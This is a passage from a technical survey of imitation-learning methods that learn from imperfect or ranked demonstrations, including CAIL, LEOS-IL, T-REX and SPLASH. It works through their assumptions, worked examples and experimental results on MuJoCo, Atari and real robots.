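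RIL fails when good data is in the minority. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the factor becomes negative once the learner's optimal share passes 20%, and the classifier that minimizes the loss then labels good pairs as bad. RIL also assumes that the learner is always a blend of the two policies, which is doubtful for a robot because it may pass through gaits that neither policy uses.

### A partial ranking

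People may find it easier to rank a few trajectories than to estimate probabilities. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) uses a ranking of 5% of the trajectories to learn a weight for every state-action pair. Its method, CAIL, runs AIRL on the weighted data and adjusts the weights if the inferred reward puts the ranked trajectories in the wrong order.

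Each round has three steps:

1. CAIL takes a trial step of AIRL training with the current weights.
2. It works out how small changes in the weights would have altered the ranking error after that step, and changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error.
3. It goes back to where the trial step began and takes a real step with the new weights.

CAIL lowers the weight of a state-action pair, such as a collision, if doing so would have helped the reward rank the trajectories correctly. A person ranks whole trajectories, but the weights apply to individual pairs, so CAIL can keep the good part of a trajectory that later fails.

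Zhang and colleagues prove that the ranking error never rises if the step that improves imitation also points in a direction that improves the ranking. This is a substantial assumption, since whether the two directions agree depends on the data. Reaching the best weights also requires the error to be a convex function of the weights. Even then, the weights are best only in the sense that they minimize the ranking error. That error is zero once the ranked trajectories are in the right order, after which they give no further information about the weights.

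The experiments covered two MuJoCo tasks (Reacher and Ant) and two robot arms, one simulated and one real, that had to carry a bottle past an obstacle. CAIL had the highest average return in all four experiments. Its lead over the closest competitor was statistically significant on Reacher and the real arm, but not on Ant (p = 0.14) or the simulated arm (p = 0.10). For 2IWIL, Zhang and colleagues turned the ranking into evenly spaced scores, which they acknowledge are probably inaccurate.

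When Zhang and colleagues removed the optimal demonstrations from the Ant data, CAIL still did best, now by a significant margin. AIRL's return rose at first and then declined, which they explain as convergence to the average return of the demonstrations. The averaging argument predicts this result, which gives some experimental support to the claim that AIRL inherits its demonstrators' errors.

A ranking can reveal an error only if some ranked trajectories contain it and others don't. If every owner detours around the same table, any ranking of their recordings reflects other differences and gives CAIL no basis for reducing the detour's weight.

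### Scores from another environment

Confidence labels may be easier to collect in a simulator than on a real robot. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Adversarial Confidence Transfer* (Cao, Wang and Sadigh, 2022) trains a confidence predictor in an environment with labels and transfers it to one without them. The two environments can have different states and actions, for example if one has a robot arm with three joints and the other has an arm with seven.

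The method assumes that the environments correspond. Whenever two states match, every action in one environment must have a counterpart in the other, and taking both actions must lead to states that also match. The method doesn't need to be given the pairs of matching states.

One method first trains two networks on the labelled demonstrations. An encoder turns each state-action pair into a list of numbers, and a decoder turns that list into a confidence score. Both networks are then fixed. A new encoder, for the environment whose demonstrations are unlabelled, learns to produce lists that a discriminator can't distinguish from the first encoder's. The original decoder can then score the unlabelled pairs.

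Matching single pairs could align the wrong ones. In Cao and colleagues' example of two robots making a burger, placing the bottom bun in one kitchen might be matched with placing the lettuce in the other. Their discriminators therefore also compare short sequences of steps, since the bottom bun always comes first. Other discriminators compare sequences of predicted scores. Cao and colleagues report that their method achieved the highest return of those they compared in three simulated environments and on a real robot that had to reach a target.

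Comparing predicted scores pushes the new scores to have the same overall distribution as the old ones, which is a problem when the proportion of good recordings differs. If half of the simulator recordings are good but only a tenth of the real ones are, a perfect match would give high scores to many bad recordings. The method also still needs a labeller, whose mistakes carry over with the scores.

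### The identity of each demonstrator

Large data sets often record who made each demonstration, and Pan and colleagues use this record in place of confidence labels. Their method, LEOS-IL (latent expertise and optimality scoring), assumes the mixture model with a separate skill α_i for each demonstrator, so a pair that comes mostly from skilled people is probably good. The demonstrators' skills are unknown, so the method estimates skill and quality together.

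#### From identity to a score

In the test with six demonstrators, skill ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 and each demonstrator supplies the same number of pairs. Under the model, a pair from the optimal policy has a 30% chance of having come from the best demonstrator and a 3% chance of having come from the worst. For a pair from the bad policy, these chances are reversed. The predictions of a classifier trained to identify who produced a pair therefore provide information about the pair's quality.

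Let f(x) be the probability that x is optimal in a data set where half of the pairs are, and let μ_i be the share of the pairs that demonstrator i supplied. Then the probability that demonstrator i produced x is

P(i | x) = μ_i · [α_i · f(x) + (1 − α_i) · (1 − f(x))] / (the sum of the same expression over all demonstrators)

LEOS-IL trains a network to output f, passes the output through this formula, and compares the result with the true identity. After training, it drops the formula and uses f as the *optimality score*. If the skills are correct and at least two of them differ, the network that predicts identity best also gives the correct scores.

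The formula depends on each demonstrator's skill, which is unknown. LEOS-IL first draws the skills at random between 0.1 and 0.9 and trains the scorer on these guesses. It then sets each demonstrator's skill to the fraction of their pairs that score above one half, retrains the scorer, and repeats these two steps.

Because the method learns from its own labels, a bad start can lead it to estimate that all demonstrators are equally skilled. Pan and colleagues detect this by calculating the variance of the estimated skills, and restart the method if it is below 0.0005. This check would also reject correct estimates for six demonstrators whose true skills are evenly spaced and span less than about 0.06, so the method would keep restarting. A few expert queries at the end show whether the labels are inverted.

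#### Why similar demonstrators are hard to score

In the test with skills from 0.1 to 0.9, the estimated skills were off by less than 0.004 on average, and one start was enough. In the test with skills from 0.05 to 0.15, the method needed between three and ten starts on average, depending on the task, and its estimates were too high. On Walker they ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, but the six demonstrators were in the right order.

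Demonstrator identity is much less informative when all the demonstrators are poor. A pair from the bad policy has a 16% chance of coming from the best of these demonstrators and an 18% chance of coming from the worst. Such pairs make up nine tenths of the data and are almost useless for telling the demonstrators apart, so the scorer has to find the remaining tenth.

It found nearly all of the good pairs but also accepted many bad ones. *Precision*, the share of pairs labelled optimal that are optimal, was between 43% and 79% after this stage. This could be partly because f assumes an evenly mixed data set, which sets the threshold for "optimal" too low when only a tenth of the pairs are good. But this can't explain most of the errors. On Ant, with the same two policies and threshold, the scorer wrongly accepted about 0.1% of the bad pairs in the test where skills differed widely and 11%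 in the test where they were uniformly poor.

When Pan and colleagues varied the number of expert queries on Ant, precision was 52% in the runs with five queries and between 75% and 80% in the others. The queries are used only to decide whether to flip the labels, so the difference probably comes from the random starts.

The even mixture is a setting that the user has to choose, and with poor demonstrators, a small change to it can make the scorer fail. Pan and colleagues tried other reference shares on Ant. At 0.45, precision rose to 88%, but at 0.4 the scorer labelled every pair bad, and at 0.6 precision fell to 12%. With widely differing demonstrators, any value from 0.3 to 0.8 worked well. One half worked well in both tests, but the theory doesn't explain why the safe range should be centred there when only a tenth of the data is optimal.

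#### Refining the scorer during training

The learner now practises in the environment, using soft actor-critic with −log(1 − f) as its reward. Its early behaviour leads to states that appear in no demonstration, where the scorer's output is unreliable. LEOS-IL therefore retrains the scorer in each of 200 rounds, on a loss with three parts:

- The identity loss from before keeps the scorer consistent with who produced each pair.
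- A penalty applies when the scorer gives high scores to the learner's own pairs.
- A *mixup* term blends a pair from a set of presumed-optimal demonstrations with one of the learner's pairs. If the blend is 70% demonstration, the scorer should output 0.7.

The presumed-optimal set is the highest-scoring fraction k of the demonstrations. LEOS-IL reselects it after each round until it hardly changes for five rounds in a row, and then freezes it.

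Freezing is essential. Without it, the return on Ant fell from 6,085 to 2,130 with widely differing demonstrators and from 5,932 to 1,018 with poor ones. Pan and colleagues explain that a learner close to the optimal policy produces pairs that resemble the good demonstrations, so the penalty on the learner's pairs causes the scorer to start selecting the wrong demonstrations.

In the test with poor demonstrators, precision rose during this stage:

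| Task | Before refinement | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 52% | 98% |
| HalfCheetah | 74% | 99.9% |
| Swimmer | 79% | 88% |
| Walker | 43% | 92% |

Both better scores and the choice of k contribute to the increase. Pan and colleagues set k to the true share of optimal data, which is 0.5 in one test and 0.1 in the other. On Ant, the scorer had labelled about 5,900 pairs optimal when only 3,000 were, so keeping the top 3,000 would remove many false ones even if no score changed. The version without reselection, which reached only 3,316 on Ant, also lacked this cut, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the cut from that of better scores.

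In practice, a LEOS-IL user wouldn't know the true share and would have to guess it when setting k. A low guess is safer. On Ant, guessing too low did little harm, with a return of 5,888 at k = 0.05, while guessing too high reduced the return to 3,663 at 0.15 and 1,757 at 0.2.

#### When the highest score belongs to the optimal policy

Even if the scores are exact, a learner that maximises them may not behave optimally. Suppose bad recordings of the cleaning robot also end at the dock but reach it by a roundabout route. The direct step into the dock is then a sign of a good robot and might score 0.99, while charging, which every robot does, scores about 0.5. These scores give rewards of 4.6 and 0.69. If the robot can leave the dock, it would hardly ever charge, because going in and out repeatedly earns 2.3 per step on average, even if leaving earns nothing.

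Pan and colleagues state a condition that rules out such behaviour. Write R(x) for the reward −log(1 − f(x)). For every policy π that the learner could adopt, summing over the pairs that the optimal policy visits, the condition is

Σ ρ_π(x)² · R(x) / ρ_opt(x) ≤ Σ ρ_opt(x) · R(x)

The square penalises policies that concentrate on a few state-action pairs, since visiting a pair three times as often as the optimal policy adds nine times as much to the left side. If the condition holds, the policy with the highest total reward has the same occupancy measure as the optimal policy. The proof also requires that the scores are exact and below 1, and that the learner never leaves the pairs covered by the data.

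These conditions are demanding. A total of this kind always has a maximum at some deterministic policy, so the conditions can't all hold if the optimal policy sometimes takes different actions in the same state. A robot learning to walk will also constantly leave the recorded data. Pan and colleagues call the theorem "deliberately conditional" and don't claim that their tasks satisfy its conditions.

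The theorem also describes a fixed scorer, but LEOS-IL's scorer changes during training. If the learner kept going in and out of the dock, the penalty on its own pairs would lower the score for entering. The second stage therefore works much like GAIL with the presumed-optimal set as its demonstrations. GAIL trained on the truly optimal pairs earned similar returns, which suggests that most of LEOS-IL's success comes from finding those pairs.

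### Retesting the earlier methods

Pan and colleagues compared LEOS-IL with WGAIL, RIL and ILEED. ILEED, a 2022 method by Beliaev and colleagues, also uses demonstrator identity, but it models bad behaviour as random actions and learns without interacting with the environment. The table gives average returns over five seeds.

| Task | Skill of demonstrators | WGAIL | RIL | ILEED | LEOS-IL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
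| Ant | 0.1 to 0.9 | 1,744 | 102 | 1,428 | 6,085 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 to 0.9 | 4,336 | 1,632 | 1,526 | 8,751 |
| Swimmer | 0.1 to 0.9 | 116 | 29 | 17 | 305 |
| Walker | 0.1 to 0.9 | 665 | 1,187 | 440 | 3,959 |
| Ant | 0.05 to 0.15 | 972 | 2 | 1,377 | 5,932 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.05 to 0.15 | 3,976 | 964 | 3,768 | 7,335 |
| Swimmer | 0.05 to 0.15 | 49 | 45 | 34 | 195 |
| Walker | 0.05 to 0.15 | 704 | 1,140 | 605 | 2,962 |

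LEOS-IL earned at least 1.8 times as much as the best of the three in every row. The older methods often did no better than plain GAIL on the same data.

Pan and colleagues ran all these baselines themselves, and some of the conditions favoured their method, LEOS-IL. RIL requires more than half of the data to be optimal, and neither test met this requirement. LEOS-IL had the demonstrators' identities, five expert queries and the true share of optimal data, while WGAIL and RIL had none of these. They didn't rerun UID, although it needs no labels and had outperformed WGAIL when optimal data was scarce. CAIL and confidence transfer are also missing from the comparison.

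Wang and colleagues found that WGAIL matched the optimal policy on Ant when half of the data was optimal, but in this comparison it earned about a quarter of the optimal return. The two experiments used different reinforcement learning algorithms, data and versions of the task, any of which could affect a method that depends on the discriminator's state early in training. The comparison shows that WGAIL's success doesn't carry over reliably to new settings, but it doesn't show that the original result was wrong.

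ILEED's score on Swimmer depends on when training stops. The table uses the average of the last five checkpoints, which is 17 in the first test. The best checkpoint in that test scored 345, as much as the optimal policy, but choosing it would require the true reward. On Ant, even the best checkpoint scored only 2,189.

With these reservations, the comparison is good evidence that identity is a valuable substitute for labels when the mixture model holds. Real demonstrators also differ in ways unrelated to skill. If one owner always passes the table on the left and another on the right, the classifier can tell them apart by style, and the formula would treat that as a difference in quality. The simulated demonstrators don't have such styles, so the experiments don't test this case.

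### Repairing demonstrations

Weighting discards or discounts bad pairs, but a method can also try to correct them. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) does this with a *diffusion model*, a network trained to turn noisy data back into clean data. The method adds random noise to the recorded pairs, which masks small errors, then uses the model to remove both the noise and the errors. A learner can then imitate the corrected pairs with GAIL or behavioural cloning.

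For example, suppose that good steering at one point in the hallway averages 10 degrees and varies by about 1 degree, while slips add a random error of about 2 degrees. If both follow bell curves, the best estimate for a recorded angle of 14 degrees is 10.8, so the correction removes most of the slip.

The repair works because the model has learned good steering. If it had learned from an owner who habitually steers at 14 degrees, it would treat 14 as normal and leave the error uncorrected. Training the model only on pairs that seem clean could help, but choosing those pairs is the same problem that the weighting methods face. Changing an action also makes the data inconsistent, because the next recorded state resulted from the original action.

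### The limit of selection

Whatever it uses in place of confidence labels, a weighting method multiplies the frequency of each recorded pair by some number. A pair that never occurs keeps a frequency of zero under any weight, so weighting can only select from the behaviour in the data.

Selection can still produce a policy better than any of its sources. Suppose one owner goes straight past the first table but detours round the second, and another owner does the opposite. Weighting individual state-action pairs can keep the good half of each route, so the learner makes no detours even though every recording contains one. WGAIL and CAIL are designed to achieve such improvements. Methods that estimate the share of the data that comes from a single optimal policy are designed only to recover that policy.

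Neither kind of weighting helps when the right action is missing from the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues list among CAIL's limitations that it needs demonstrations containing useful knowledge for the task. A neural network may generalise to actions slightly different from the recorded ones, but the weighted objective does not push those differences towards better performance. If the only demonstrator moves at half speed throughout, the imitation target also moves at half speed, however the recordings are weighted.

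## Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations

To do better than an owner who always steers at about half speed, the cleaning robot needs a reward that also applies to speeds the owner never reached. T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation) learns such a reward from demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best. Brown and colleagues contrast it with maximum-entropy methods, which search for a reward that justifies the demonstrations, while T-REX searches for one that explains why some are better than others. The demonstrations can all be poor, as long as they differ enough in quality to rank.

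### A method without a discriminator

T-REX first trains a network to give a higher total reward to higher-ranked trajectories. This is ordinary supervised learning and needs no interaction with the environment. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy on the fixed network's output. The learned reward depends only on states, so the demonstrations don't have to include actions. T-REX is not an adversarial method, since it has no discriminator and its learner doesn't try to match the demonstrations.

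*A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022) describes both adversarial imitation and learning from ranked demonstrations as training a reward to satisfy rankings between behaviours. GAIL and AIRL use a single ranking, which places the demonstrator above the learner, and apply it to the learner's latest behaviour in every round. T-REX uses only rankings between recordings. GAIL therefore pushes a learner that has overtaken the demonstrator back towards the demonstrator's behaviour, whereas T-REX doesn't require the reward to rank the demonstrator above the learner.

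However, Pan and colleagues point out that with a fixed reward, the learner may reach states unlike any in the demonstrations, where the reward network's output is unreliable. Unlike GAIL, which trains its discriminator on the learner's new behaviour in every round, T-REX never updates its reward network on that behaviour. They also object that T-REX needs a lot of expert ranking, but this is less convincing because the Atari experiments used only 12 recordings per game, which make 66 pairs.

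### The ranking loss

Write R(A) for the sum of the network's rewards over trajectory A. T-REX turns the predicted returns of two trajectories into a probability that B is the better one:

P(B better than A) = exp R(B) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

If the ranking puts B above A, the loss for the pair is −log P(B better than A). Training adjusts the network to lower the sum of this loss over many pairs.

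Suppose the robot's speed can range from 0 to 10. In one recording the owner drives it at speeds 1, 2 and 1, and in a better one at 2, 3 and 2. Let the reward at each step be a weight w times the speed, so the predicted returns are 4w and 7w.

| w | Predicted return, slower run | Predicted return, faster run | Probability that the faster run is better | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.7 | 43% | 0.85 |
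| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 57% | 0.55 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 95% | 0.05 |

Training therefore makes w positive. The recordings never exceed speed 3, but if w is 1, the reward for speed 10 is 10, so reinforcement learning would train the robot to move at full speed. This is reward extrapolation, and it can produce behaviour that no weighting of the recordings could.

The extrapolation depends on the form of the reward as much as on the ranking. A reward with a separate number for each speed could fit the ranking equally well by scoring speeds 2 and 3 above speed 1, but its value for speed 10 would be arbitrary. A neural network is somewhere between these two cases, and how it extends the trend to faster runs depends on its design and training. We also can't confirm from the ranking that faster is still better at speed 10, where the robot might hit the table legs.

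The formula is the Bradley-Terry model of preferences. It has the same exponential form as noisy rationality, but it describes the person who ranks the recordings rather than the person who made them, so an owner who detours 19 times out of 20 no longer makes the detour look valuable. But if the ranker prefers recordings with a detour 19 times out of 20, the best-fitting reward favours the detour by 2.9, as in the earlier calculation for a demonstrator with a bad habit.

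### Training on snippets

Sixty-six pairs are very few examples for a neural network, so T-REX trains on thousands of pairs of short snippets cut from the trajectories. Each snippet is given the same rank as its trajectory. Snippets are 50 steps long on MuJoCo and 50 to 100 observations long on most Atari games.

Some of these labels are wrong because both good and bad trajectories contain a mix of good and bad moments. Suppose the robot moves well in 70% of the snippets from the better recording and in 40% of those from the worse one. If we pick one snippet at random from each, the label is wrong 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the time and right 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the time. In the other 46%, the two snippets are about equally good. Among the pairs that differ, 22% have the wrong label. The network can still learn to give better snippets a higher reward because correct labels outnumber wrong ones, but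 the errors shrink the difference in reward.

On Atari, Brown and colleagues found that it helped to require the snippet from the better game to start no earlier than the one from the worse game. Without this restriction, a late stage of a bad game could count as worse than the opening of a good game, even though the player had got further in the bad game. The restriction also favours rewards that rise as a game goes on. The restriction didn't help on Enduro, a racing game in which a learner trained on short snippets scored no points. For Enduro, they used whole games with most of the frames removed.

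Comparing snippets of equal length can't determine whether a constant should be added to the reward. Adding 1 to the reward of every state adds 50 to the total of every 50-step snippet, so no comparison changes. But if a run can end early, a positive constant acts as a survival bonus, like the one in GAIL's reward. On Atari, T-REX passes the reward through a function that keeps it between 0 and 1, so each extra step adds to the total regardless of the ranking.

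### What a ranking rules out

A ranking excludes the all-zero reward, which fits any demonstrator's behaviour. The all-zero reward gives both trajectories in a pair a predicted return of 0, but a reward consistent with the ranking must give the better trajectory a higher return. In the table above, the all-zero reward has a loss of 0.69, and any small positive weight lowers it. When snippets have equal length, a ranking excludes every constant reward for the same reason.

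Rankings also add information about behaviour that a good demonstrator never shows. Brown and colleagues give an example with three choices in their D-REX paper, which can be adapted to the robot. From the hallway, it can enter the dock, stay where it is, or fall down the stairs. A perfect demonstrator always enters the dock. A reward of 1 for docking and 0 for everything else makes that choice optimal, but it treats waiting and falling as equally bad. If someone later blocked the way to the dock, a robot trained on this reward would have no reason to avoid the stairs. Ranking recordings of the three outcomes, with docking above waiting and waiting above falling, rules this reward out.

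Sikchi and colleagues note that even infinite expert data can't determine the order of all trajectories, whereas preferences can. Brown and colleagues prove that a complete ranking of all policies leaves no more rewards possible than knowing only the optimal policy does, because the ranking includes every comparison between the optimal policy and another one.

### Each comparison as a cut

To measure how much a comparison tells the learner, Brown and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, which are numbers that describe a state. Write w for the list of weights and Φ for a trajectory's discounted feature totals. Its return is then w · Φ, and a ranked pair requires that

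w · (Φ_better − Φ_worse) > 0

Geometrically, this cuts the space of possible weights with a hyperplane and rules out all weights on the wrong side. Brown and colleagues call the remaining volume the *reward ambiguity*.

Suppose the features are total speed and number of bumps. Someone prefers a run with speed 7 and 3 bumps to one with speed 4 and 2 bumps, so 3w_speed + w_bump must be positive. This rules out half of all possible weights. They also prefer speed 6 with 1 bump to speed 5 with 4 bumps, so w_speed − 3w_bump must be positive too. The boundaries of these two constraints are at right angles, so a quarter of the possible weights remain. All of the remaining rewards give speed a positive weight, but their weight on bumps ranges from a severe penalty to a small bonus.

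If each new comparison is a random cut that removes half of the remaining possible rewards, k comparisons leave a fraction 2^−k in expectation. Seven leave 1/128, or 0.8%, so about seven are enough to remove 99% of the possible rewards. Brown and colleagues derive this result with several simplifications and acknowledge that sampling random cuts is infeasible in practice.

Real comparisons are often redundant. If the ranker also prefers speed 9 with 4 bumps to speed 6 with 3 bumps, the condition is again 3w_speed + w_bump > 0, which rules out no further weights. In this two-feature example, two cuts whose directions differ by only 10 degrees leave 47% of the weights instead of 25%. Recordings from successive stages of one training run may well produce such near-repeats, because they tend to differ in the same ways. A ranking of 12 trajectories gives 66 pairwise comparisons, but the 11 between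 neighbours already imply the other 55.

Even random comparisons don't always halve the set of remaining rewards. The derivation assumes that the next comparison is equally likely to eliminate any wrong reward, but a reward close to the true one agrees with it on nearly every comparison and is hard to eliminate. With two features and cuts in random directions, the average fraction left after k comparisons is 1/(k + 1), or one eighth after seven. Halving is a good approximation for the first few comparisons when there are many features, since most wrong rewards are then far from the true one. Progress slows later, but this matters less because the remaining rewards increasingly resemble the true one.

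A small remaining volume doesn't guarantee a good policy, though. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) constructs data sets on which a T-REX-style ranking method retains a substantial error. Under the reward it learns, the truly optimal policy falls short of the best return by at least a fixed amount. The paper's own method can make the corresponding error arbitrarily small on the same data.

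Kim and colleagues replace the ranking with an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible. Each limit excludes some rewards, and adding demonstrators can only exclude more. This also works for demonstrators who are equally good but specialise in different tasks, where a strict ranking isn't available. But someone has to supply the limits, which is harder than saying which of two recordings is better. The limits also don't exclude a constant reward, under which every policy is optimal. Kim and colleagues need extra steps to avoid it, whereas T-REX needs only a single strict comparison.

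### Robots that outrun their demonstrations

For the MuJoCo experiments, Brown and colleagues partially trained an agent on the true reward using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They saved a checkpoint every five training steps, recorded one 1,000-step trajectory from each, and ranked the trajectories by true return. T-REX received only the worst ones, in overlapping sets called stages. For example, Stage 1 on HalfCheetah contained the nine worst trajectories.

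The table shows the distance each robot travelled. The last column is for a PPO agent trained on the true reward.

| Task and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by return | T-REX, ranked by time | PPO on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 199 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 199 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 199 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 15.9 |
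| Hopper 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 15.9 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 15.9 |
| Ant 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 182 |
| Ant 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 182 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight cases. The exception was Ant at stage 2, where it fell far below the best demonstration. Its gain on Ant at stage 1 was tiny compared with what the robot could do. Brown and colleagues also compared the learned rewards' predicted returns with the true returns on trajectories much better than any in the training data. The two were strongly correlated on HalfCheetah and Hopper but less so on Ant, which is consistent with T-REX's weaker results there.

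In the HalfCheetah videos, the robot crawls in the stage 1 demonstrations, and T-REX learned a similar but faster crawl. T-REX reached a gait that Brown and colleagues call near-optimal only with stage 3 demonstrations, in which the robot already moved much better. The learned reward apparently favoured both speed and the demonstrator's way of moving.

In a further test, Brown and colleagues ranked the recordings by when the agent had produced them, assuming that a learner improves with practice. The results were broadly similar, so watching someone learn may substitute for a ranking. They report that these policies beat GAIL everywhere except Ant stage 2, but their figures show a second exception, Hopper stage 3, where the GAIL agent travelled 12.6.

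Two features of the setup helped T-REX. The main ranking came from the true reward and contained no mistakes. The agent's training reward also included MuJoCo's standard penalty for large joint forces, which was not learned from the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues found that this penalty alone does not make the robots move forward, so the learned reward was still necessary.

### Atari games

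On Atari, T-REX learned from 12 ranked demonstrations per game, again recorded from checkpoints of a partially trained agent. Brown and colleagues hid the on-screen score and number of remaining lives so that the network couldn't infer the ranking from them. They then used PPO to train an agent on the learned reward for 50 million frames. The table also includes a second set of runs in which people ranked the demonstrations.

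| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Correct pairs in human ranking | T-REX, human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

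Given the true ranking, T-REX outscored the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, all except Hero, and scored more than twice as high in four. On Pong and Q*bert, the learned reward tracked the true score poorly despite these gains.

Each T-REX score is the best of three training runs, which makes the method look better than it would in practice, because a user without access to the true score couldn't tell which run was best. If the scores of different runs follow a bell curve, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. This is unlikely to explain T-REX's score of 221 against the demonstrator's 32 on Breakout, but it could matter on Seaquest, where the margin is smaller. The comparison also puts T-REX at a disadvantage, because its score is an average over 30 games, while the demonstrator's is from its single best game.

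Brown and colleagues also compare T-REX with a 2018 method by Ibarz and colleagues, which combines demonstrations with preferences collected during training. That method used 3,400 preference labels and surpassed its best demonstration in three of nine games, but its demonstrations were much better than T-REX's, which left less room for improvement. Of the seven games common to both evaluations, T-REX scored higher in three (Breakout, Q*bert and Seaquest).

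### Human rankings and human players

Brown and colleagues tested how well T-REX tolerates ranking errors by starting from the correct order of the stage 1 Hopper demonstrations and repeatedly swapping adjacent ones. T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs, and performance declined gradually beyond that. These errors are mild, because adjacent trajectories in the ranking differ least.

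Human rankings of the Atari demonstrations were much less accurate. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, watched two videos side by side and chose the one that showed better play. Brown and colleagues collected six judgements per pair, took the most common answer, and dropped pairs with a tie or a majority for "Not Sure". This left 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs for each game. They report accuracies of 63% to 88%, but their detailed results include 59% for Enduro.

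T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. Ranking accuracy alone doesn't explain which five. On Beam Rider, T-REX did as well with 37% of the pairs wrong as with none wrong, but it failed on Pong with only 20% wrong. The snippet timing rule may have helped on Beam Rider. Even when the workers preferred the worse demonstration, the snippet labelled as better usually came from a later point, so the network could still learn to reward progress. Enduro was the only game without this rule, and T-REX scored almost nothing there with human rankings. But Enduro also had the least accurate ranking, so either cause could explain the failure.

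A majority vote removes random mistakes but not shared ones. If the six judgements were independent and nobody chose "Not Sure", workers would need to be right only 55% of the time for the majority to be right 63% of the time. So on Beam Rider, either the workers were almost guessing or many of them misjudged the same videos. Brown and colleagues suspect that some workers chose at random. They expect demonstrators who rank their own games to do better. However, a demonstrator with a mistaken idea of good play would also use that idea to rank the games.

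In another experiment, Brown and colleagues used human demonstrations. For each of five games, they selected 12 recordings of novice players and ranked them by true score.

| Game | Best novice game | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 0 |
| Ms Pacman | 1,360 | 551 |
| Q*bert | 875 | 6,869 |
| Space Invaders | 470 | 1,092 |
| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 20,000 |

T-REX outperformed the best novice in three of the five games, so its success is not limited to demonstrations from half-trained agents. It failed, as it had on Hero, on the two games that involve navigating a maze while balancing several aims. None of these experiments combined human demonstrations with human rankings, the combination a real user would most likely have.

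Rating demonstrations could take less work than ranking them. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, learn a reward from labels such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". Twelve recordings need 12 ratings, whereas ranking them in pairs can take up to 66 comparisons. They report that their method, R4, matched or beat earlier rating-based and preference-based methods on simulated robots, with both human and simulated ratings. However, three labels don't show which of two recordings in the same category is better.

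### Longer tasks and opponents

Later work keeps T-REX's loss but changes other parts of the method. *TROFI* (2025) trains a reward on a ranked subset of a recorded data set, then uses it to label every state in the rest of the data, so the policy can learn from the recordings without interacting with the environment.

In *SPLASH!*, Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) address the long games on which T-REX failed. They argue that short snippets work for running because the robot repeats the same motion, so each snippet shows the whole behaviour. In a long game, one snippet may show an attack and another a defence, so comparing them makes little sense. SPLASH therefore compares whole games, keeping only one state every four seconds.

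SPLASH's test task is capture-the-flag between two teams of two boats. The timing rule for snippets is harmful here because it can label the end of a lost game as better than the opening of another. SPLASH instead trains the reward to be higher at the end of a won game than at the start of any game, and lower at the end of a lost one. A further term discourages sudden jumps in the reward.

SPLASH ranks games by how many random actions the experimenters added to a cloned policy, as in D-REX, and then discards pairs whose order contradicts the final score or result. The experimenters excluded the better games from its training data to test whether the reward could extrapolate to them. SPLASH's predictions were closer to the true reward than D-REX's at every level of performance. During a game, its reward rose when its own team captured a flag and fell when the opponents did, while D-REX's fluctuated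 without a clear pattern. But SPLASH used the score, which largely defines success in this game, and D-REX did not.

Crowley and colleagues also played three games with real boats on the Charles River in Boston against a hand-written opponent, and won one, lost one and drew one. They take this as evidence that SPLASH can learn accurate rewards for tasks of real-world complexity. But the boats used the policy cloned from human play, and no policy in these experiments was trained on the learned reward. It is therefore unknown whether optimising that reward would produce better play than the demonstrations.

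The cloned policy won 99 of 100 games in simulation. The human demonstrators had chosen among ready-made behaviours such as "attack" and "guard" instead of steering directly. A policy cloned from the steering commands in the same games won only two of 100.

### Critiques in place of rankings

A ranking shows that one demonstration is better than another, but not where the worse one went wrong. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses written comments to supply this detail. For each recorded state-action pair, a rule-based program writes a short text on how far the task has progressed, whether the action is good, and how to correct the movement. A small language model learns to predict this text from the state and action.

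The learner then clones a separate set of expert demonstrations, with an added penalty when the language model assigns the expert's comment a lower probability for the learner's action than for the expert's own. The method uses neither a ranking nor a learned reward, and the learner never practises in the environment. The suboptimal demonstrations are used only to train the language model to tell good actions from bad ones.

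Yang and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated tasks. Critiques raised the success rate of behavioural cloning from 55% to 80% on putting a lid on a box and from 34% to 47% on pushing two blocks to their targets. The gain was less than one percentage point on parking a car and on inserting a peg. Gains were mostly smaller for diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random one.

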